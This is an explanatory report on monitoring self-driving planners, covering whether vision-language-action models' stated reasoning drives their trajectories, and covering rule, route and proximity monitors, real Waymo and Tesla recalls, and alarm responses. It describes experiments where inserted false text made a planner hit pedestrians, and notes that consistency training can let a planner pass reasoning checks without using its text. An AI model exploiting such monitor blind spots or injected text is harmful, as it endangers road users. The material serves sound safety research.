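A reasoning check compares two outputs of the same network, the text and the trajectory, so what a match means depends on how much the text influences the trajectory. If the text doesn't influence it, a match may show only that the same images affected both in the same way. If the text strongly influences it, a mistake in the text can carry over to the trajectory, and the two will match even though both are wrong.

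Alpamayo's training is meant to connect the planner's stated reasoning to its driving decisions. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, each text in the training data is tied to one explicit driving decision and includes only its causes. The NVIDIA team wrote these texts because earlier collections often described scenery irrelevant to the car's behaviour, or cited events that had not yet happened when the planner had to decide.

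In work at Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026, *VLADriveBench*) tested whether a planner's stated reasoning affects its trajectory. They let the planner write its text, replaced that with text of their own, and measured how far the planned trajectory changed, keeping the images and random numbers the same. Putting the planner's own text back in changed nothing, so the procedure did not disturb the planner. They tested the first Alpamayo model (R1), Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION, another VLA, on an empty road in the CARLA simulator.

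| Inserted text | Alpamayo 1.5: change in distance planned for 2 s | Alpamayo R1: same | ORION: change in distance planned for 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road is clear, accelerate | +0.08 m | +0.05 m | +0.17 m |
| Stop for a pedestrian in the lane | −0.35 m | −0.04 m | +0.19 m |
| Stop for a stationary car in the lane | −0.39 m | −0.07 m | Not tested |

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. The changes look small, but they add up when the planner keeps receiving the same text. After 5.9 seconds, a car given the false text about a stationary vehicle was 20 metres behind one that drove normally. R1 responded in the same direction but much more weakly. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to extra training that rewarded Alpamayo 1.5 when its text and trajectory agreed, although Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data.

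The text affected ORION's planned trajectory regardless of its meaning. When the text called for a stop, ORION planned to drive farther. A text that did make it slow down shortened the planned distance by 0.43 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.42 metres, and replacing every word with "depicts" shortened it by 0.82 metres.

Yet ORION's texts usually matched its driving better than Alpamayo's did. When a stopped car blocked the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, the speed change in ORION's text matched its plan 92% of the time, compared with 13% for Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues explain that Alpamayo had braked early and was already crawling while its text still called for braking. A high match rate is therefore poor evidence that the text controls the car, and a low rate can result from a harmless difference in timing.

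The strong connection in Alpamayo 1.5 also means that false text can cause a collision. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle in the simulated road and kept inserting a false statement that the road was clear. Without the statement, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane, presumably because that obstacle was less ambiguous in the images.

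On a residential road, the planner made such a mistake on its own. Its text described speed bumps and animals that were not there, and the car got stuck in all four runs. When the researchers inserted the text about a clear road, the car completed the route every time. A reasoning check probably would not have raised an alarm in the failed runs, because the car's behavior matched its text.

Alpamayo learned from real images, so CARLA's artificial ones are probably harder for it to interpret, and it may rely more on the text as a result. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of the effects as an upper limit for real driving, but they expect the effects to have the same direction there.

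### Better driving without better reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the planner actually arrives at its trajectory, and a text can be functional without being faithful.

One study compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, with a person judging whether each reasoning text fitted the scene. The trajectories often improved even when the text stayed much the same or got worse. Improvement in one therefore did not guarantee improvement in the other, though the text may still have affected the trajectories. Similarly, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, 2026) found that, among 13 models, those that answered questions about causes in a traffic scene more accurately did not plan more accurate trajectories.

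Foutter and colleagues then trained a planner of their own to be more consistent. Its text has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre. A second network, Pinocchio, checks five links:

- The description fits the images.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
- The trajectory carries out the manoeuvre.
- The trajectory fits the justification.

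On about 20,000 driving scenes recorded in Germany, all five links held in 61% of cases for Pinocchio, compared with 43% for a planner trained only for accurate trajectories. Pinocchio's average distance from the human driver's path was slightly larger, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the results and also provided the labels Pinocchio was trained on, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's particular standards.

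Such training could also make a reasoning check less informative. Foutter and colleagues point out that a planner can pass all five checks and still compute its trajectory without using the text. A planner rewarded for matching its text would set off fewer alarms but not necessarily drive more safely.

### Do the text and the trajectory fail together?

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) looked for warning signs in the text of the planner's stated reasoning. At NVIDIA, they ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of image damage, including noise, fog, darkness and glare. The trajectory moved by 21.8 metres on average when the damage changed any word of the text, and by 4.1 metres when the text stayed the same.

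The published deviations appear to combine the differences at all 64 positions into a single number. They average about 10 metres over all cases, but the trajectories were on average only 2.0 metres from the human driver's path with clean images and 2.3 metres with the worst damage, so two such trajectories can't be more than about 4.3 metres apart on average. If the deviations do combine all 64 differences, the typical difference at each position was about 2.7 metres when the text changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't. The ratio between the two groups is 5.3 to 1 either way.

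Priyadershi and Frtunikj then treated a change in the text as an alarm and any deviation above five metres as unsafe. On the same reading, five metres works out to only about 0.6 metres per position, so many of these "unsafe" plans may have been harmless.

| Damage to the images | Unsafe plans flagged | Alarms that were correct | Other plans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 79% | 82% | 4% |
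| Light fog | 77% | 82% | 4% |
| Darkness | 64% | 84% | 13% |
| Heavy fog | 60% | 84% | 10% |
| Very heavy noise | 63% | 85% | 27% |

This alarm needs a clean image of the same scene for comparison, and a car in fog doesn't have one. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing texts from successive moments instead, but have not tested this. The planner also asserted that the lane ahead was clear just as confidently when the images were damaged as when they were clean.

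They also limited the planner's text to a single token, a word or part of one. The average distance between the planner's path and the human's rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, so writing the text seems to help. But a planner trained to write an explanation may also do worse simply because the limit cuts it off. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link between changed texts and changed trajectories as a correlation, since the text and the trajectory may both depend on the same processing of the images.

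### Why the measured match rates disagree

Yu and colleagues found two-thirds of Alpamayo 1.5's texts usable, but *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) reports a worse result for Alpamayo R1. According to the paper's abstract, in 300 runs across 100 scenes, the text fitted the scene only 42.5% of the time and missed 94 pedestrians. Consistency between text and trajectory averaged 48.3%.

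| Study | Planner | Method | Match between text and trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Drive the Thoughts* | Alpamayo 1.5 | Human judgement, usable texts only | 74% |
| Mayumu and colleagues | Alpamayo R1 | Keywords and rules about motion | 48.3% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Alpamayo 1.5 | Speed changes only | 13% to 100%, depending on scene and distance |
| Nguyen and colleagues | ORION | Speed changes only | 74% to 100% |
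| Foutter and colleagues | Their own, before and after consistency training | Gemini, justification against trajectory | 43% and 71% |

Some of the spread probably comes from the planners, since Alpamayo 1.5 had extra training to make its text and trajectory agree, but the method also matters. The label-matching monitor of Yu and colleagues flagged 22 of 100 pairs, close to the 26 that people considered mismatches, yet only nine pairs were on both lists. A monitor can therefore flag a plausible share of plans overall and still misjudge many individual plans, which are what it has to get right. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes the same gap between written plans and actions in other robots.

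Foutter and colleagues also tested hazards that a planner rarely meets, using Gemini to add fires, falling cyclists and cars driving the wrong way to 66 recorded scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 described a proper response to the hazard in 16.9% of cases and planned a proper trajectory in 15.4%. In one scene, it wrote that it would yield to a cyclist but steered without slowing down, a mismatch that a reasoning check could have caught.

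But neither the text nor the trajectory responded in at least two-thirds of the scenes, even assuming the two never responded in the same scene. A reasoning check might find nothing wrong in those scenes, as with the closed road in Plan 4. The painted images were unlike anything in the planner's training, and Foutter and colleagues warn against using the rates to measure driving ability.

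## What do recent road incidents show about the limits of both kinds?

The closed road in Plan 4 of the junction example has real counterparts. In 2025 and 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, recalled its cars because they had driven into flood water, entered closed freeway lanes and passed stopped school buses. The published accounts of these problems mention almost no collisions and don't suggest that the cars were on the wrong road.

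Waymo and Tesla don't publish detailed descriptions of their monitors, so the statements below about what alarm a proximity monitor or route check would have raised are inferences from reported behaviour. Waymo's recall reports don't specify how much of its planner is a neural network. Recalls also can't show how often monitors succeed, because a dangerous plan that a monitor stops in time rarely leads to a recall.

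### A flooded road that the car had detected

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes an empty Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and described the defect as slowing without stopping for such water on faster roads.

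A proximity monitor probably had nothing to measure its distance from in a flooded lane with no vehicles, unless it treated water as an obstacle. A route check would also have passed the plan if the road was on the route.

There was probably enough time for a better check. At 40 mph (17.9 metres per second), a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, plus nine metres for a half-second delay. A 6.4-second trajectory at that speed covers 114 metres. If the car had detected the water at that distance, a monitor with access to both the plan and the detection would have had over three seconds to raise an alarm.

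On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, but it did not change how they behaved when they reached floodwater. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the flooded road in San Antonio and adds that Waymo was working on further software safeguards. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The weather limits were evidently not enough, although some of these streets may have been slower ones outside the scope of the recall.

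### Closed ramps and coned-off lanes

Waymo's next recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 vehicles and came after its cars had entered freeway construction zones 13 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six of these entries in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

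A route check would probably have accepted all 13 plans, because a freeway with one closed lane is still on the route, and a closed ramp stays on the route until someone updates the map. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone despite the signs, the lights and the police in the distance.

Whether a proximity monitor would have reacted depends on how it handles cones. A car that crosses a line of cones at a shallow angle has much less room than the spacing suggests. If the cones are 24 metres apart and the car crosses at six degrees, the opening measured across its path is

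$$24 \times \sin 6^\circ \approx 2.5 \text{ metres}$$

A car two metres wide would have about 25 centimetres of clearance on each side. A plan-collision check that treated each cone as an obstacle and required half a metre of clearance would raise an alarm, but a monitor that detects only people and vehicles, like the emergency brake that Hiratsuka and colleagues built, would not raise one. Beyond the cones, the lane may be empty until the first lorry or worker.

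Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, drove through cones and flares that closed four lanes of a freeway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was engaged. Either way, a check for lane closures could have raised an alarm at the cones, while a proximity monitor might have reacted only to the patrol car.

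Waymo's June remedy improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, gave these zones higher priority over other freeway hazards and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes another 11 times between 1 October and 9 November. Three of these were on 9 November, three days after the company changed its operating limits to keep cars away from closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

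California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The incidents behind the order include three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. On 20 November it announced a recall over the closed lanes and was still working on a remedy (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The recall covers 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The California ban stays until Waymo satisfies the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

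Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, the figure doesn't count cases where a car drives through a roadworks zone without hitting anyone.

### Police officers and school buses

The DMV's other example was a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow down and hold back the vehicles behind them. On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass the patrol cars running one on Interstate 280. Potter reports that footage shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. A proximity monitor could have reacted to the swerve, but not to the attempt to pass if the car kept enough clearance. The car was presumably still following its route along the freeway.

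Waymo's school-bus recall is the clearest evidence that a car can avoid collisions and still break traffic law. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 cars that could stop for a bus and then move off too early. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the software in some cars then wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus.

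Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from its cars driving past stationary buses. It said the sensors for detecting and avoiding people and vehicles were fully functional as the cars did so. A car passing a stationary bus with room to spare and nobody in view would not trigger a proximity monitor. It would not trigger a route check either, because the route continued past the bus.

The remedy stopped the software from prioritizing "don't block the bus" over "stay stopped". But The Straits Times reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether an update from late 2025 had failed, because most of the violations it was examining came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

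Another Waymo recall did involve a crash. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of the filing, the car moved forward because the junction looked clear, and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

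A proximity monitor would have raised an alarm once it detected the other vehicle, but the obstruction probably hid that vehicle until it was too late to stop. The officer's signal protected the car from traffic its sensors couldn't detect.

### Cars in the wrong lane

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD concerns mistakes that a route check seems better suited to catch. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the investigation began in October 2025 and covered 2.88 million vehicles and 58 reports of traffic violations. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so a person has to supervise it and intervene if necessary.

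In 22 of the drivers' complaints, crash reports and media reports that NHTSA reviewed, a Tesla had allegedly entered the opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed a double yellow line while driving straight, or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. In 11, a Tesla had allegedly gone straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane. Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3* reproduces these counts. NHTSA warns that some complaints describe more than one kind of failure, so the counts can't be added together.

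How much a route check would catch depends on how detailed its map is:

- If the car turns into the wrong end of a one-way street that is not on its route, even a check that only identifies the road raises an alarm.
- If the car turns into the correct road but on the wrong side, its heading matches the route. Only its sideways position is wrong, by about one lane width, or 3.5 metres. A check with a 1.5-metre tolerance and an accurate lane map would catch this, but a check that only identifies the road would not.
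- If the route goes straight on and the car does so from a turn-only lane, it takes the correct exit. Unless the route specifies lanes, the check accepts the plan.

A proximity monitor would accept all three if no other vehicle were near. The reports don't establish which route each car had, so nobody can use them to calculate how many alarms a route check would have raised. Some drivers also complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do, which makes it harder for the human supervisor to catch a bad plan early.

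Tesla's release notes for version 12 described FSD's city driving as a single end-to-end neural network. But NHTSA asked Tesla for information on all versions of the system, so some of the reports may not involve a learned planner of that kind.

### Is the road open, and is the manoeuvre lawful?

A car can keep a safe distance and follow its route into a road that is closed, flooded or forbidden. Detecting this requires a rule monitor, which compares the planned trajectory with traffic law and the condition of the road. The rules can be simple, but the monitor needs the right information to apply them.

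| Waymo incident | Rule that would have applied | Did the car have the information? |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | Don't enter water that may be too deep | Yes, it detected the water |
| Closed ramp | Don't pass a closure sign | No, it failed to recognise the signs |
| Coned-off lane | Don't cross a line of cones | Unclear |
| School bus | Stay stopped while the lights flash or the arm is out | Yes, it was stopping or had stopped |
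| Officer's hand signal | Wait until the officer lets the car go | Yes, until traffic hid the officer |

In three of the five cases, the car detected what mattered but still did the wrong thing. A rule monitor could have caught those plans even if it relied on the planner's detections. The closed ramps are harder because, as with Plan 4, the monitor would have needed information the planner didn't have.

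Suppose a car with such a monitor approaches a red traffic light at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), and its planned trajectory crosses the stop line in four seconds. The plan may be lawful, because the light could be green by then. If the monitor raised an alarm immediately in such cases, many of its alarms would be false.

The monitor can wait to raise an alarm until the car reaches the last point from which it can still stop. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 24 metres and a half-second delay adds seven, so that point is 31 metres before the line. If the light is still red there and the newest plan still crosses the line, the monitor raises the alarm. If the light turns amber when the car is already closer than 31 metres, the monitor should let it continue. At a steady speed, the car reaches the line within 2.3 seconds, before a three-second amber phase ends.

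The rule monitor also has to identify which light applies to the planned manoeuvre, because a green arrow for traffic going straight on doesn't permit a left turn. To do this, it needs the same information as a route check, namely which exit the trajectory takes.

### Rules that need a memory

The traffic-light rule uses only the current signal, the car's position and the plan. A rule for the officer's hand signal has to take earlier events into account. If the rule is "wait while an officer is signalling stop", it no longer applies once a passing lorry hides the officer. A better rule is

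$$\text{stop}(o) \;\rightarrow\; \text{wait until } \text{go}(o)$$

Here o is one particular officer. After o signals the car to stop, the car must wait until the same officer signals it to go.

| Moment | Rule based on the current view | Rule with a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Officer signals stop | Wait | Wait |
| Traffic hides the officer | No restriction | Wait |
| Officer reappears and waves the car on | Go | Go |

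If the reported account of the May crash is accurate, the second rule would have rejected the plan to move forward. Rules of this kind have to follow the same object from one scene to the next, and Woodlief and colleagues (2025) proposed scene-flow specifications for them.

The rule with a memory could also leave the car waiting forever if the officer leaves or a colleague takes over. The monitor needs a way to cancel the instruction, such as a signal from another officer or a decision by a remote human operator. It also has to recognise that the person who reappears from behind the lorry is the same officer, or another with the authority to let the car go.

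### Which rule comes first?

Waymo said its software had the wrong priorities in both the cone and school bus incidents. The software put avoiding other hazards above staying out of a construction zone, and getting out of the bus's way above staying stopped. An engineer could give a separate monitor an explicit ranking, like the seven ordered driving rules that Chakraborty and colleagues used to score plans.

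A fixed ranking will sometimes be wrong too. An officer can wave a car through a red light, and roadworks often direct traffic across a double yellow line. If a load falls off the lorry ahead, an empty coned-off lane may be the safest place to go. These cases need exceptions, but each exception could also allow a bad plan. The school-bus failure came from a sensible exception that applied when it shouldn't have.

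### Closures the car can't see in time

Information about planned roadworks exists before the car sets off. The mission monitor that Tsai and Hariri tested could treat a closed ramp as a restricted region if someone had marked it as one. Waymo's June remedy included similar operational changes, meant to better identify planned construction zones and keep cars out of them.

Police can close a road within minutes, so a map prepared in advance won't show the closure. The California DMV adopted rules for such closures in April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Emergency officials can now send a company an electronic boundary around an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to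 Be Cited*. A car at 65 mph travels about 3.5 kilometres in that time, so cars already close to the area still have to recognise the closure themselves.

Some rules also change with the time of day. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that NHTSA was reviewing a petition about Tesla's fleet of roughly 1,000 robotaxis. The petition claims that they drive too fast in active school zones. To catch such speeding, a monitor would need to know the school's hours or recognise the zone's warning lights. A map with a single speed limit for the street would not be enough.

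### How rare are the violations?

The 13 construction-zone entries behind the June recall happened over 37 days, when Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week, or at least 2.6 million in total. A rule monitor that caught all 13 but also wrongly stopped one trip in 10,000 would have raised about 260 false alarms, for a precision of about 5%.

Many of those trips never used a freeway, so a monitor active only on freeways would have raised fewer false alarms. Some entries may also have gone unrecorded. But with these numbers, for at least half of the monitor's stops to be correct, it could wrongly stop no more than about one trip in 200,000. None of the monitors in the experiments described so far has demonstrated a false-alarm rate near that low.

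## How fast does each kind react, and what should an alarm make the car do?

In *Gating Before Commitment*, Xu and Sankar (2026) timed two monitors on a replay of one real crash. In the front-camera video, an oncoming pickup truck passes the car on a two-lane country road. The car then corrects its position in the lane, crosses the centre line, leaves the road and rolls over. The video's title describes the car as a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 13.2.8.

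Xu and Sankar had no access to Tesla's planner, so they wrote a simple substitute that steers towards the lane centre detected in the video. Without a monitor, the substitute also left the road. They tested two monitors on it. The first, a boundary check, tests whether the next second of the planned trajectory stays inside the road corridor. The second, an "intent gate", tests whether the planned manoeuvre fits the situation between the car and the other vehicle. The gate's reference is a small language model's classification of the traffic, so it is neither a route check nor a reasoning check.

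| Time after the pickup has passed | Event |
|---|---|
| 100 ms | Boundary check flags the plan |
| 167 ms | Measurable drift begins |
| 234 ms | Intent gate raises its alarm |
| 400 ms | Car leaves its corridor |

The boundary check was faster because it needs only one 100-millisecond planning cycle. It tests where the car will be in a second, so it can flag a bad plan before the car drifts. The gate needed another cycle and about 34 milliseconds of computing. That left 166 milliseconds before the car went outside the corridor, during which a car at 80 km/h would travel 3.7 metres. These times exclude processing the camera images, which the team did beforehand.

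Only the gate kept the car on the road. It did so in all ten replays, but these count as one success because they repeat the same decisions on the same video. When the gate raised its alarm, the software blocked further sideways corrections and steered the trajectory gently back to the lane centre. With the boundary check alone, the car was bound to leave the road, because the team had set up that check to record a signal without changing the plan. The check could have triggered the same repair 134 milliseconds earlier than the gate did.

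### How the gate scores a plan

The language model receives a short text record of each nearby vehicle's position, closing speed, heading and lane ten times a second. It picks one of five labels: yield, block, merge, pass or uncertain. A table then gives the mismatch between that label and the car's own planned movement. For example, if the label is "pass" and the plan crosses the lane, the mismatch is 0.8.

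The score combines the mismatch, d, with the model's confidence in its label, c, and a running average smooths the result:

$$s_t = (1 - c_t) + d_t, \qquad \bar{s}_t = 0.7\,\bar{s}_{t-1} + 0.3\,s_t$$

In the replayed crash, the model chose "pass" with a confidence of 0.51 while the plan crossed the lane. The raw score was therefore 0.49 + 0.8 = 1.29, which adds 0.39 to the average. The final version of the gate has a threshold of 0.35, so this one cycle was enough to exceed it. The first version had a threshold of 0.55, so it also needed some score left over from earlier cycles.

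Low confidence raises the score even when nothing is wrong with the plan. The first version made this worse by giving the label "uncertain" a mismatch of 0.5, which treated uncertainty as half a conflict. In 5.9 minutes of ordinary driving from nuScenes, it raised nine false alarms, or 1.54 a minute, all caused by that mismatch value. The second version sets the value to zero and doesn't let an uncertain label trigger a repair. It raised two false alarms, or 0.34 a minute.

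That is still about 20 an hour, but the rate is based on only two events, and its 95% Poisson interval runs from about 2.5 to 74. The nuScenes test also ran at two cycles a second instead of ten, which gave the score fewer chances to build up. On eight minutes of motorway video, the second version raised 60 false alarms. Its lane detector looks for a yellow centre line, and those roads had none.

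### Four more crashes and a simpler rule

Xu and Sankar also searched 801 crash videos for cases in which the car itself went wrong shortly after passing or meeting another vehicle, and found four.

| Crash | First version: alarm relative to drift | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| After an oncoming car | 0.7 s before | 1.0 s before |
| After overtaking | 1.4 s before | 1.4 s before |
| After a pass (first clip) | 0.8 s before | 0.8 s before |
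| After a pass (second clip) | 0.1 s before | 1.1 s after |

The repair didn't keep the car in its corridor in any of the four cases, with either version. The car was already at the edge of the corridor when the alarm came, and the five-second clips are too short to show whether an earlier response could have kept it inside.

In the first version, the alarm on the last clip sounded just before the drift, but only by coincidence, because it came from the same faulty table entry as the nine false alarms. Correcting the entry removed the false alarms, and the alarm on the last clip then came late. The team had committed in advance to a test that required an alarm before the drift in all five crashes, and reports that the second version failed it, with three out of five.

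They also tested how much the language model contributes by replacing it with a geometric rule that scores 1 whenever the predicted movement crosses a lane and 0 otherwise. The full score was faster in four of the five crashes. But the geometric rule did much better on 2,257 recorded tracks of other vehicles, 394 of which had a conflict. With both methods set to a false-positive rate of 9.3%, the geometric rule detected 80% of the conflicts and the full score detected 23%.

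The second test somewhat favours geometry, because its definition of a conflict is based partly on sideways movement, which the rule measures directly. But the language model was trained on labels based on the same definition, and it still identified only 23% of merging vehicles and 5% of yielding ones. At that setting, each method flagged only about 5% of the conflicts before they began.

A simple test of the planned path was the quickest monitor in the main crash, and a different form of that test was the most accurate on ordinary traffic. The replay therefore doesn't show that checking intent is faster than checking geometry. The gate's advantage was that its alarm triggered a sensible response.

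### From a log entry to a full stop

A car can respond to an alarm in at least six ways.

| Response | What the car does | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Carries on and saves the plan for review | An engineer's time |
| Slow down | Follows the plan at a lower speed | A delay and some risk from behind |
| Replan | Takes another trajectory, from the same planner or a second one | Small, if the other trajectory is good |
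| Repair | Changes only the faulty part of the plan | The car may lose a manoeuvre it needed, such as passing a parked van |
| Stop | Brakes in its lane or pulls over | Blocked traffic and rear-end crashes |
| Ask a human | Hands over to a driver, or waits for a remote operator | A delay that grows with the number of cars asking |

Slowing down allows more time to check a possible obstacle, with only modest drawbacks. With braking of 4 m/s² and a half-second delay, a car needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 13 metres from 30 km/h. If the monitor detects a possible obstacle 25 metres ahead, a car travelling at 30 km/h can therefore slow down while the monitor checks again, and still stop gently if needed. A car travelling at 50 km/h would have to brake harder to stop in time.

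The response should also depend on what the alarm is about. In the junction example, Plan 2 turns into the path of an oncoming car, so the car should brake. Plan 3 takes the wrong road, but that road is empty, and braking hard in the middle of the junction would create a danger. If the wrong road is legal to enter, the car can take it and compute a new route. If it is one-way in the other direction, the car has to stop before entering.

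What the car should do also depends on whether a driver can take over. NVIDIA's safety report distinguishes driver-assistance systems, which return control to the driver after a failure, from more automated ones, which must keep operating safely until they reach a "minimal-risk condition". This usually means stopping in a safe place, so a driverless car that stops in a live lane only partly meets the requirement.

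A weak response can cancel out a good monitor, as it did in the failed mission-level runs that Tsai and Hariri examined.

### Searching for a way round before braking

The system in *AutoAgent0*, which rejects plans with low scores, treats braking as the last option. A separate detector, which uses cameras and lidar (laser ranging), gives its rule-based verifier a picture of the scene. If none of the learned planner's trajectories passes, the system starts a search:

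1. A vision-language model receives the camera images, the route instruction and the reason for the rejection. It picks a manoeuvre from a library of fifteen, which includes waiting, creeping forward, reversing, changing lanes and going round an obstacle.
2. A conventional program turns the manoeuvre into several trajectories with different speeds and sideways distances.
3. The verifier checks each of these and accepts the best one that passes.
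4. If none passes, the model receives the new rejections and picks a different manoeuvre, up to a limit of three calls.
5. If the search fails, the car brakes.

The team tested the system on Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes with ordinary and unusual hazards. In the tests with the SparseDriveV2 planner, they added the system's parts one at a time, which separates the effect of the alarm from that of the response.

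| What happens when the verifier rejects every plan | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Car brakes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Car brakes, with improved detection | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Car searches for a recovery, then brakes | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Same, with perfect information about the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Braking alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes because it often stopped and couldn't continue. Compared with braking using the same detection, the recovery search raised the success rate by nine percentage points but almost tripled the number of collisions, because a car driving round an obstacle is more likely to hit something than a stationary one. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious those collisions were, which the count doesn't measure.

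The choice of manoeuvre matters. When the system picked one at random, its success rate was 73.0%, lower than with simple braking, and it had 0.210 collisions per route. In one run, the model tried to pass a blocked lane on the right and failed. It then reversed to make room, tried the right side again and finished the route without a collision.

The weakest planner, UniAD, gained the most. Its success rate rose from 32.0% to 69.0%, while BridgeDrive's rose from 85.0% to 90.3%. UniAD and SparseDriveV2 use only cameras, so some of their improvement probably comes from the lidar and the extra detectors rather than the search.

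The team also compared the full system with other monitors added to SparseDriveV2, using 160 routes with one run each. The planner alone succeeded on 63.8% of routes, and *AutoAgent0* succeeded on 83.8%. A monitor that braked when the car broke the RSS safe-distance rules lowered the success rate to 55.6%, and one that slowed the car when the planner's own scores were uncertain lowered it to 46.3%.

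These competing monitors were at a disadvantage because their response replaced the planner's trajectory only if it received a higher PDM-style score, which rewards progress. In one scene, animals crossed the road and the RSS monitor signaled for braking, but the planner's trajectory scored higher, so the car drove on and collided. The uncertainty monitor acted only after three warnings in a row, and in one run the warnings stopped too soon and the car hit a pedestrian.

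### The simulator waited for an answer

The verifier typically took 12 milliseconds for one trajectory and 79 for a batch, on shared graphics processors. The vision-language model is far slower. On 20 saved situations, the median request took 4.4 seconds with GPT-6 Astra, 4.7 with Claude Opus 5 and 8.9 with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which ran on a local processor.

At 50 km/h, a car covers 65 metres in 4.7 seconds. In the experiments, the simulator paused until the answer arrived, so the car didn't move during the delay. The team acknowledges that its results therefore don't demonstrate protection during such a delay on a real road, and that a real car would need separate low-level safety control in the meantime.

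The delay matters less if the car has already stopped behind an obstacle. A fast geometric check could brake the car, and the slow model could then plan a way around the obstacle. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a similar division of work in its cars. According to the company, vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, so they supply hints about unusual scenes while faster networks handle the immediate driving.

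Reasoning checks that use a slow language-model judge have the same limit, but the judge could still decide whether to log a plan or whether a stopped car should start moving.

### When the response does the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It should have stayed there, but it tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. According to Cruise's November 2023 recall report, the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull out of traffic.

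A fallback is also a planned trajectory, so it needs its own check. An engineer could reasonably have listed pulling over as a safe fallback, since it is usually safer than standing in a lane. A plan-collision check would probably have passed this pullover too if the car no longer detected the pedestrian beneath it. A stricter rule would forbid the car to move after hitting a person until a human has confirmed that it may, and it would not have depended on detecting her again.

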